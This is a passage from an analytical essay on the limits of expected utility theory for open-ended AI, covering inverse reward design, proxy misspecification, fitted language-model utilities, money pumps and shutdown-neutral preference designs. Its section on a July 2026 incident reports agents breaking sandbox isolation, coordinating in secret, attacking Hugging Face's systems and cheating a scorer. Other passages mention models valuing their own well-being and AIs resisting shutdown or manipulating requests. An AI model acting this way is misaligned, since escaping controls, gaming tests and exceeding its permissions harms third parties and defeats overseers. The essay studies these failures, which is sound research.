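This uncertainty changes nothing if the robot maximizes expected reward, because that amounts to using the average weights. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A detour over 12 squares of dirt is worth −12. A shortcut over 6 squares of dirt and 2 of lava has an expected value of −6, so the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot evaluate each route using whichever sampled weights are worst for it. The shortcut is then worth −26, and the robot takes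 the detour. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, the robot is cautious because it doesn't follow Savage's rule.

They tested the method in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In one of the two simplest versions, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the other, it had two sets of sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test. In two harder versions, it had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer's program either learned to estimate this reward from 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain or sorted each square into a familiar type and scored the type.

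Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when lava had no feature of its own. With every method, robots entered lava much more often when the program first sorted squares into known types than when it left them unclassified, because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

The method makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. This drawback matters more for an open-ended AI than for a robot on a grid. The method also needs a standard of comparison, because adding a constant to all the features can change which option has the better worst case. The average behavior in training worked best as the standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, but a company ten years from now may not resemble anything in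 the AI's training. Their method also requires that some weighted sum of the features come close to the true reward, which is another form of realizability.

They expected the next step to be a robot that asks the designer about rewards it is unsure of. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method and describes several ways to make the robot cautious, such as assuming the worst case for each state or for a whole path. Asking the designer would solve the pot-of-gold problem, as long as the designer can judge whatever the robot has found.

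### When a proxy leaves something out

Inverse reward design lets an AI reason about gaps in its reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts to explain why there will always be gaps. People leave contracts incomplete because complete ones are impossible or too expensive to write, some terms are too costly to enforce, and they expect to learn more later. The paper suggests that AI researchers should likewise design for a lasting difference between an AI's utility and a human's.

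*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to show how much harm a gap can do. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a function C that also rises with each attribute must stay at or below zero. The AI receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

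For example, let x be the company's sales and y the safety of its products, measured on scales that can go below zero. The owners' utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and limited resources keep x + y at or below 0. The proxy depends only on sales.

| Sales, x | Safety, y | Proxy, −e^(−x) | Owners' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.39 | −7.52 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.14 | −7.52 |
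| 4 | −4 | −0.02 | −54.62 |

The proxy improves at every step. The owners gain at first, because the company had been neglecting sales, then lose what they had gained, and then far more. If they checked the AI only during the first step, they would conclude that the proxy was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete proxy under two conditions. Take any utility level u. First, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least as good as u must be compact, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than u. Second, some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The AI's actions then eventually push utility below u. If the AI's path converges as the proxy approaches its maximum, utility stays at or below u in the limit.

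The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy value among the possible states at least as good as u. From there, the AI can slightly reduce an attribute the proxy omits and slightly increase one it includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so it must be worse than u. An AI that keeps raising the proxy therefore can't remain among the states at least as good as u.

Compactness fails if the owners' utility is x + y, because they lose nothing when the AI trades one unit of safety for one unit of sales, however often it does so. The result therefore depends on diminishing returns or rising costs, which are common but not universal. Under Savage's postulates, utility also has a lower limit, so the condition cannot hold for every level u. But the proof treats each level separately, so even with a bounded utility function, the AI still pushes utility below any level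 for which the set is compact.

One remedy is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But this is hard to do for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the AI can waste resources. It could destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny increase in sales before anyone reacts, so the best guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

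The people supervising the AI can do better if it doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with them. At each interval, they should give it a proxy for the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent. In the first row of the table, the sensitivity is about 7.4 for sales and 0.14 for safety, so they should reward sales. In the second row, both are 1, so they should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining this method with the first remedy leads to the best possible state if the proxy at each interval covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity.

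These guarantees assume that people can compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those they leave out of the proxy, and that their only difficulty is communicating what they value. But the owners of an open-ended AI may also leave out an attribute because they have never thought of it, and then they can't notice that it has become the most important one.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

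Nobody writes down a utility function for large language models to maximize, but training may still give them preferences, and researchers have tried to measure these. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

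They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 percent of the time.

Larger models fit this description better, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The fitted utilities suggest that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

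It is less clear what these numbers are utilities of. Like Jones's convertible, "You receive a kayak" is not a final consequence. A model's low rating of AI property rights might reflect a low value placed on the rights themselves or a prediction that they would cause disorder. Its exchange rates between lives might likewise reflect different assumptions about who the people saved would be. Forced choices record only the combined effect of such beliefs and values.

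One test by Mazeika and colleagues bears on whether utilities stay consistent when an outcome is divided into more specific ones. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" can come true in several ways, one for each candidate. Larger models came closer to giving it the utility that Jeffrey's averaging rule requires. The result is encouraging, but the models could already name the candidates, so it doesn't show that the utility of a broad outcome stays correct when someone discovers a way for it to come true that nobody had thought of.

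Another test used open questions instead of pairwise choices, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answer with the utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 percent of cases. This is far better than chance when there are many options, but the pairwise utilities still don't predict a large share of the choices.

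### Rewording, new contexts and graded outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software repairs. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated in GPT-4o and a smaller related model.

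These changes leave the model's task the same. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) changed the task by asking five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. Across 50 outcomes, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within some categories changed considerably. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

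A ranking can remain stable while rates of exchange change this much. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b. If two goods have the same a, the rate of exchange between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. If a is 0.4, a shift of 0.36 in one good's b changes the rate by a factor of about 2.46. The fitted utilities typically range from about −3 to 3, so a shift of that size would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes.

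The study also tested rankings of 15 countries by qualities such as culture and democracy. For about 77 percent of country-quality pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least, so being more capable evidently doesn't make a model's answers less dependent on context.

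A defender of fitted utilities could reply, as Savage did about the tennis racket, that choosing an option for a Reddit post and choosing it for a school essay may be different consequences. An author can then suit the choice to the readers without being inconsistent. This is a fair defense of the model's rationality, but it also means that a utility function fitted without any context describes only choices made without context, and an AI at work always chooses in some context.

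In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the outcomes. They took statements from the original list and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made it worth choosing and three with more. Each statement and its variations formed a ladder of seven steps, and 100 ladders remained after unsuitable ones were discarded. Models chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and fixed statement if it never chose a better step less often than a worse one.

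The standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 58.6 percent with it on. A smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, did better in both modes, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent. Reasoning helped every version, but coherence by this measure didn't consistently increase with size.

The test is strict, because a single different choice out of 20 can cause a failure, and Ajayi and colleagues use other measures to check for general trends. It also depends on AI models' judgment of what counts as better, since one model wrote the ladders and another checked their order. A model with unusual but consistent values could therefore fail. However, a model that is insensitive to the differences would pass, because its choices would stay the same along the ladder. The failures therefore come from actual reversals, which a utility fitted to the original statements would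 not have revealed.

### Whether preferred outcomes affect other work

Fitted utilities might also fail to predict what a model does when it isn't choosing between outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the models' work.

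Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of its comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the judges saw no reliable difference. The models could have done better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

This doesn't quite prove that the preferences have no force. How much reason an agent has to work harder depends on the utility at stake multiplied by the probability that its effort will bring about the better outcome. A model that doubts the sponsor exists may therefore rank the outcomes sincerely and still make no extra effort. Harmful promises did have an effect, though their sponsors were no more believable, which counts against this explanation. But training to avoid assisting with harm could produce that effect without any calculation of consequences. To tell the explanations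 apart, researchers would have to measure what the models believe about the promise, as Yamin and colleagues measured beliefs about diagnoses.

### From held-out questions to new ones

The 94.4 percent figure is impressive, but it measures a limited kind of generalization. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs. Researchers can ask about some of the pairs, fit a mean and a variance for each outcome, and predict the rest. Accurate predictions are good evidence that the model ranks those 500 outcomes fairly consistently, which a model answering at random would not do. But the fit can predict a held-out pair only if both outcomes appear in other pairs the researchers asked about. It assigns no utility to an outcome missing from the list, such as a government takeover of the company's product.

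Mazeika and colleagues changed a small model's preferences by training it to agree with a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. They had built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes, so the average outcome appeared in about 68 of them. Unless they kept some outcomes entirely out of training, nearly every outcome in the test questions would also have appeared in the training questions.

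A formula that predicts utilities from a model's internal activity could cover more outcomes, since researchers can apply it to a new outcome as soon as the model reads its description. They would have to check the predictions on whole categories of outcomes left out of the fitting, and in contexts other than the original one. The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that such predictions would be more reliable about which broad categories a model prefers than about its rates of exchange. The company's AI would need those rates constantly, for instance to decide how much money to spend on making an injury less likely.

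## What the restriction implies for how open-ended AI will behave

The company's AI will act whether or not anyone can justify its utility function. One common prediction about such machines is that an AI built on expected utility theory can't get beyond small worlds, so its goals are less worrying. The opposite prediction, also common, is that any sufficiently capable AI will end up maximizing expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't.

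### From a limit on the theory to a limit on the machine

The economist Naudé (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that expected utility theory restricts AI to narrow applications, where concerns about alignment may become less urgent. He calls a system aligned when it does what it is supposed to do and does no harm.

Naudé argues that AI developers build systems that maximize expected utility. Following Savage and Binmore, he takes expected utility theory to apply to small worlds, where one can always look before one leaps. He holds that the AI systems of 2023 all did this and were further restricted by their data and algorithms, so they all operated in small worlds. He concludes that the dangers of these systems, which included chatbots and search engines, were matters of safety and perhaps shouldn't be called alignment problems. *The Future Economics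 of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022), the longer paper from which he developed this argument, concludes more strongly that AI that stays in the small world of Bayesian maximizers poses little threat of misalignment.

The argument mistakenly infers a limit on what a machine can do from a limit on where Savage's theory applies. Suppose a flood closes the roads on a Friday night, and the bakery's software has only ordinary Saturdays among its states. Savage's theory no longer justifies the number of loaves the software chooses, but the software still sends the order. Every small-world act is also a grand-world act, so any act the machine chooses from its decision table also has the effects that the table omits.

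Two of the works that Naudé cites describe machines that keep acting when they leave their small worlds, but act less well. In a simulation by Kuriksha, agents learned how much to save in an environment with little wealth, then saved badly when he moved them to a richer one. Wagner, another economist, warns that narrow systems might not behave rationally outside their own domain. Such failures are a reason to worry more about alignment.

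The first step is doubtful too. Naudé treats the loss functions and reward functions of machine learning as equivalents of utility functions. When a program trains a network to sort images, for example, it adjusts the network to reduce the expected number of mistakes. But the finished network needn't rank acts by expected utility, inside a small world or outside it, so a restriction on expected utility theory may have no bearing on what the network can do.

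### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents left the small world of a test in July 2026. The company was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and agents with different tasks were supposed to work separately. Without being told to, the agents found ways around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test.

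OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, and one from the safety group Redwood Research work at the company for a total of six days to examine the agents' behavior, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the investigators' main figures: about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

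The test's designers had constructed a small world in which an agent would work on a piece of software inside an isolated virtual computer and either find the answer or fail. This small world left out the possibility that an agent would look for the answer in another company's systems, or that agents with unrelated tasks would pool their work. It also provided no good way to stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned.

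The agents also had a mistaken model of the test. Some had read a published description of it and concluded that a correct answer wasn't enough, because the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, so the days they spent on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept such cheats.

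The incident refutes the general inference, though not Naudé's description of the systems of 2023, which he was writing about. These agents had a narrow task with a well-defined score, but they still acted outside what their designers had modeled. They did harm and didn't do what they were supposed to do, which is a failure of alignment by Naudé's own definition.

In 2024, Johannes Jaeger and co-authors claimed more broadly that algorithms can't leave small worlds at all. If this means that a program only carries out the operations its code allows, the claim may be true of the July agents, but that didn't make Hugging Face any safer. If it means that a program can't deal with situations its designers never listed, the incident is evidence against it.

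It is much harder to tell whether the agents were maximizing expected utility. The useless effort doesn't rule it out, because an agent that wrongly expected the scorer to reject its answer could raise its *expected* score by continuing. But OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more frequent during a run that contributed to the main model. A learned habit would explain the same behavior without any calculation of utilities. Some agents also stopped pursuing their own tasks to gather access and information for what they called the swarm. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A utility function that counts only an agent's own test score fits this behavior poorly, although a more complicated function could be made to fit.

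### Acting well outside a small world

An agent may also do well outside its small world without the methods that worked best inside it. In *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, Brighton and Gigerenzer use the name "Savage's problem" for the dangers of using small-world methods to draw conclusions about large worlds. They are especially interested in inductive inference, as when a foraging animal infers from past finds where food is likely to be. An observer who calls one way of foraging optimal assumes a great deal about how food is distributed.

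A simple rule can beat a more detailed one when there is little evidence. Suppose the company's AI has run one trial launch in each of two cities and has to predict average sales in both. Each trial result misses the true average by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units. The detailed rule predicts each city's sales from its own trial, with an expected squared error of 100. The simple rule uses the average of the two trials for both cities. If the true averages differ by d, its expected squared error is 50 + d²/4, which is less than 100 when d is below about 14. For example, the error is 66 if d is 8 and 150 if d is 20.

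A Bayesian agent can do at least as well on average if it gives each possible value of d its proper probability and mixes the two rules accordingly. But it needs a good prior for d, and an AI entering cities that nobody has studied may have to guess that prior. Success in a large world is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a Bayesian maximizer, and a designer who wants such success may have reason to build another kind of agent.

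### A money pump

The opposite prediction starts from the claim that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. Suppose the company's AI is choosing among three warehouses, which it has ranked by rent, safety and delivery speed.

| Warehouse | Rent | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Best | Second | Worst |
| Hill | Worst | Best | Second |
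| Port | Second | Worst | Best |

The AI compares two warehouses at a time on safety, speed and cost, and prefers the one that wins on more of them. It prefers the hill to the river because the hill is safer and faster, and the port to the hill because the port is cheaper and faster. But it also prefers the river to the port, because the river is cheaper and safer, so its preferences form a cycle.

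Suppose the AI holds the lease on the river warehouse and will pay 1 unit to exchange any lease for one it prefers. A trader offers it the hill lease for the river lease, then the port for the hill, and finally the river for the port. The AI accepts each offer and ends up with the lease it started with, but 3 units poorer. This cycle of trades is called a money pump, and the trader can repeat it.

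The trades show that something is wrong only if the options and outcomes stay the same throughout, so the river lease at the end has to be the same outcome as the river lease at the beginning. If the AI cares about when it holds a warehouse, "the river on Monday" and "the river on Thursday" are different outcomes, and the AI can prefer each new lease when it is offered without having circular preferences. The AI must also have discovered nothing new between trades. If it thought of flooding only after the first trade and of a strike at the port only after the second, it might have paid for three sensible changes of mind. Binmore's bank reversed its judgment in much the same way when prices fell.

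A money pump therefore takes place in a small world, where somebody has listed the leases and decided when two of them count as the same. The money-pump argument for consistent preferences is strong in that world, but it doesn't follow that an agent has to keep its preferences consistent while the list is growing.

### From exploitation to a prediction

Predicting that AI will maximize expected utility requires extending this reasoning from circular preferences to all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The philosopher Adam Bales traces the extended argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs it for AI systems at least roughly as capable as people. The first premise is that agents that violate any of the axioms are open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. The second is that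 highly capable AI won't be open to such trades. Together, these premises imply that such AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as though it maximized expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help people predict what the AI will do, because the conclusion would have little use without it. He rejects all three premises.

The axiom of continuity is a problem for the claim about sure losses. Suppose an AI refuses to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, for the sake of a modest gain. It may then pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of the disaster, a 0.1 percent risk, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. Each penny buys a lower risk of disaster, so the AI never suffers a sure loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales concludes that nobody has an exploitation argument for this axiom.

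The argument also relies on a theorem that takes probabilities as given. A separate argument, the Dutch book, is supposed to show that an agent's probabilities must be consistent. The forecaster who gave rain 0.7 and no rain 0.5, for example, would pay 1.2 units for two bets that together return exactly 1. But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, so the company's AI can't work out how probable a new regulation is just by avoiding exploitation.

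Developers will certainly work hard to make AI competent, which might lead it to avoid such trades, but Bales doubts that they will specifically try to make it satisfy the axioms. A company board that decides by majority vote can have the same circular preferences as the AI with the warehouses, if its three members rank three plans as the AI's three criteria rank the leases. Boards still vote, even in a ruthless commercial environment, so either the danger from such trades is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

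The danger may be small, partly because a money pump needs an operator who knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls all three leases. A swindler without the leases can still sell the AI a bad warehouse by lying about it, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Developers might do more good by teaching the AI about property markets than by making it satisfy the axioms.

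Full consistency also requires a lot of computation. Maximizing expected utility is computationally infeasible when the states are described finely enough, but becomes feasible when the agent groups states and acts more coarsely. Bales presents this as a point about computation, but it amounts to saying that an agent can feasibly be a maximizer in a small world. He also considers an AI that designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to move from C to A, which the AI considers a change for the worse, so the AI has a reason to give its successor the same inconsistent preferences.

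Bales still thinks that exploitation should put some pressure on AI to behave like a maximizer, especially in situations that it meets often and where somebody is likely to take advantage of it. He adds that current training methods might produce this behavior mainly in settings that resemble the training environment. On that view, an open-ended AI should behave most like a maximizer on familiar tasks. The pressure would be weakest when it encounters something like the takeover, which nobody trained it on.

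Even if the prediction were true, it would not by itself rule out any behavior. Any course of action maximizes a utility function that gives a positive value to each act the agent performs and 0 to everything else. By this standard, the AI that paid 3 units for its own lease is a perfect maximizer, and so is a machine that does nothing. The prediction rules out behavior only when combined with restrictions on the utility function (and on the probabilities). Richens and colleagues could infer a model of the world from an agent's choices because they assumed that the agent succeeded at a range of goals, and Mazeika and colleagues could test their fitted utilities because they had fixed the list of outcomes.

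Bales suggests looking for such restrictions in current training methods, or in general reasons to expect simple utility functions. An AI that gains 1 unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, has reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. An AI that wants to win only the current game has much less reason to do either. Both can satisfy every axiom, but they differ in the scope of their goals. Once someone knows how far an AI's goals extend, Bales remarks, expected utility theory may have little to add.

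### Gaps in the ranking

In "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. AI safety writers often use the term "coherence theorems" for representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which assume the axioms and derive a utility function. These theorems don't show that an agent loses something by violating an axiom. Showing that requires a separate argument for each axiom.

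Completeness is the hardest case. Suppose the company's AI prefers a profit of 100,000 dollars to a profit of 99,000, but has no preference between either sum and preventing one serious injury. This gap in its ranking differs from indifference, because an AI that was indifferent between 100,000 dollars and preventing the injury would have to prefer preventing the injury to 99,000 dollars. The AI with the gap can start with 100,000 dollars, trade them for preventing the injury, and then trade preventing the injury for 99,000 dollars. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with 1,000 dollars less.

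Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) summarize Thornley's answer in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The AI can protect itself by never accepting an offer it likes less than something it has already turned down. Having given up 100,000 dollars, it refuses the 99,000 dollars and prevents the injury. To do this, it must remember what it has turned down, but it doesn't need an exchange rate between money and injuries. They report that Petersen (2023) formalized this idea as a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

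Bales is not persuaded that the objection affects his project. Thornley asks whether AI will decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales asks whether one can describe its behavior that way. Bales defines preferences by what an agent would choose between two prospects, and he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for preferences in this sense, though he doesn't settle the matter. The example suggests how both could be right. An observer who sees the AI refuse 99,000 dollars will think that it prefers the prevented injury. Had the AI never owned the 100,000, it might have taken the 99,000. No utility function over the three outcomes can make either choice strictly better in one case and allow the opposite choice in the other. A function over whole histories of offers can, but the observer would learn very little from it.

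Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that it does. They note that many decision theorists require only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself. They also cite Laibson and Yariv's argument that competition drives the operators of money pumps out of the market, which would protect even agents with inconsistent preferences.

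Their case against expected utility as a standard for AI goes beyond decision theory. People often have no settled preference between two goods, and an AI that must rank everything will steer them towards one before they have made up their minds. They also worry that maximizers whose goals have no time limit tend to seek power and resist being switched off. They prefer tool-like AI, with consistent preferences within each task and none that extend across tasks.

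Designing such a system takes some care. Suppose the company's AI earns 10 units for each routine report that a manager requests and 2 for each difficult forecast, and it maximizes the total. It gains 8 units whenever it persuades a manager to ask for a report instead of a forecast, so it has a reason to manipulate the requests, even though its goal seems to change with each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on a later proposal by Thornley, who would use incomplete preferences to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. The AI ranks all the possible outcomes within any given sequence of tasks but has no preference between outcomes from different sequences, so it has no reason to bring about one sequence rather than another.

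The resulting agent has a complete ranking of options inside each small world, but no ranking across them. Naudé thought expected utility theory already provided roughly this confinement, but designers would have to build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do so at scale. In 2024 they could still describe most AI systems as tools that stop when they find an answer or run out of time, and that can't represent their own surroundings. But the agents of July 2026 studied their surroundings for days and looked for ways out.

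### Choosing one policy and never updating

Thornley's rule requires an agent to consider offers that are no longer open. Defenders of money-pump arguments usually deny that this is rational, because they think a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An updateless agent violates this principle more thoroughly, because it chooses one policy at the start for everything it might observe and then follows it without reconsidering. Bales mentions in a note that Scott Garrabrant thinks the exploitation argument fails under an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory.

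Suppose a supplier tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the supplier asks the company's AI for 1 unit. If it lands tails, the supplier gives the AI 10 units, but only if a copy of the AI's program shows that the AI would have given up the 1 unit on heads. Assume the copy is always right.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the coin lands heads | −1 | 10 | 4.5 |
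| Refuse if the coin lands heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless AI, which chooses its policy before the toss, will choose to pay on heads because it gets the reward on tails only if the copy predicts that it would pay. It still pays after it has seen heads. That payment is a loss by itself and makes sense only as part of a policy that would have earned the reward on tails. An AI that waits until it sees heads to decide considers only the loss of 1 unit, so it refuses. The copy predicts this refusal, so the AI gets nothing on tails either.

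Savage thought that planning ahead and deciding later lead to the same acts. His proof used P2, which lets an agent ignore the tails column when two policies have the same consequences there. Here the AI accepts whatever the supplier offers on tails under both policies, but the consequence is 10 under one and 0 under the other. The proof therefore doesn't apply, although the AI hasn't violated P2.

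The example undermines arguments that build a utility function from the separate choices an agent makes after different observations, because those arguments depend on the agent no longer caring what would have happened had it observed something else. The example is not an objection to expected utility itself, since the updateless AI still follows Savage's rule. It treats whole policies as the acts and compares their expected utilities, 4.5 and 0.

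This agent resembles the one in Savage's grand decision, which chooses once for its whole life. An agent that makes a single choice can't choose inconsistently, since going round the circle of warehouses took three choices. A trader has no series of decisions to exploit, so avoiding exploitation gives the agent no reason to rank the policies it rejects. Savage needed that ranking to derive the agent's probabilities and utilities.

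A single choice of policy is also a poor model of the company's AI. A policy can only give instructions for observations that the AI can describe when it chooses the policy, and the AI hadn't thought of a government takeover. The AI could include a catch-all instruction, such as to change nothing and ask the owners. Or it could let itself choose a new policy whenever it discovers something the old one didn't cover. In the second case it would again be making a series of decisions, and a trader who offered it the hill, the port and the river between discoveries might find it willing to pay each time.

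## Whether the boundary can be stated precisely

An AI that adopts a new policy after each discovery must judge, before the next one, whether its current model is still good enough to act on. Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and he doubted that sharp general principles existed. He took some comfort from the fact that everyone has a lot of practice at selecting them and that people largely agree in their choices. But that practice comes from decisions like buying a car or planning a picnic, and nobody has comparable experience of choosing a small world for a machine that is supposed to raise a company's value over ten years.

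### Four candidate criteria

Savage's microcosm condition applies to a small world as a whole, including its prizes. A small world is a microcosm if the average advantage of one prize over another is the same whichever small-world event happens. The boundary is precise because this equation either holds or doesn't. But an agent can't check it from within the small world, since the averages cover everything that the small world leaves out.

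Joyce's view leads to a test of individual preferences. If a small-world preference is the agent's best estimate of its grand-world preference, the estimate is right only if the preference would survive refinement, which means dividing states and consequences into more specific ones. Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, keeps Savage's distinction between acts, states and outcomes but treats all three as propositions, as Jeffrey did. To refine a problem is then to split a proposition such as "the ferry stops" into "the ferry stops because of a storm" and "the ferry stops for some other reason". Joyce wanted a theory for the problems people really face. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he faulted David Lewis's version of causal decision theory for not applying to small-world decisions.

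Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that refinement leaves expected utility unchanged as long as the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains. A preference based on expected utility can therefore fail the test only if some coarse probability or utility was wrong.

Other decision rules are less robust. Thoma and Weisberg examine Lara Buchak's rule for agents who dislike risk. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In the main example, this function is the square of the probability. Suppose winning nothing, one million dollars and five million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A guaranteed million is then worth 1. A gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a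 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing is worth 0.9901, so the agent takes the guaranteed million.

A million dollars is not a final consequence, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of utilities centered on the original value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The "certain" million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the preference switches from the million to the gamble, although every coarse utility was an accurate average. A designer who builds this kind of caution into an AI therefore can't rely on coarse utilities, even accurate ones.

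The test of surviving every refinement has a yes-or-no answer, but the agent can't complete it because it never reaches a last refinement. Thoma and Weisberg quote one response from the philosopher McClennen, on which the agent may choose its own horizon and treat whatever lies beyond it as a black box. Kim similarly argues in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* that people construct the beliefs and desires they use in each deliberation, depending on which possibilities they treat as relevant. On these views, an agent partly decides where the boundary lies, so it makes less sense to ask whether the agent has found it.

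Under Binmore's criterion, a world is small for an agent that has considered every body of evidence it might receive and has made its judgments consistent. The same problem can therefore be large for one agent and small for another, or become small for an agent after more thought. Given a fixed list of possible evidence, the boundary looks precise, because the agent can check off each entry. But the agent can't tell whether the list is complete, and it may have considered some entries less carefully than others, as Binmore's bank did when it gave only brief thought to a nationwide fall in house prices.

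Statisticians draw a fourth line, around the hypotheses. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a problem M-closed if the true model is among those under consideration and M-open if it isn't. An M-closed problem is nearly the same as a realizable learning problem. The definition is precise, but an agent can't confirm that its problem is M-closed. It can get strong evidence that its problem is M-open, as the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a coin did when it kept swinging between them. The distinction also concerns only what will happen, so an agent may have the true model of the weather and still be wrong about what heaters are worth in a storm.

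### Three machines

The criteria can disagree about the same machine. The first example is a chess program that scores 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and can affect only the board. The second is the purchasing agent that bet heaters on the ferry. The third is a research agent that must find out whether a new battery material is worth developing. It can use the internet to read web pages, write to scientists and rent computers.

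| Criterion | Chess program | Ferry-betting agent | Research agent |
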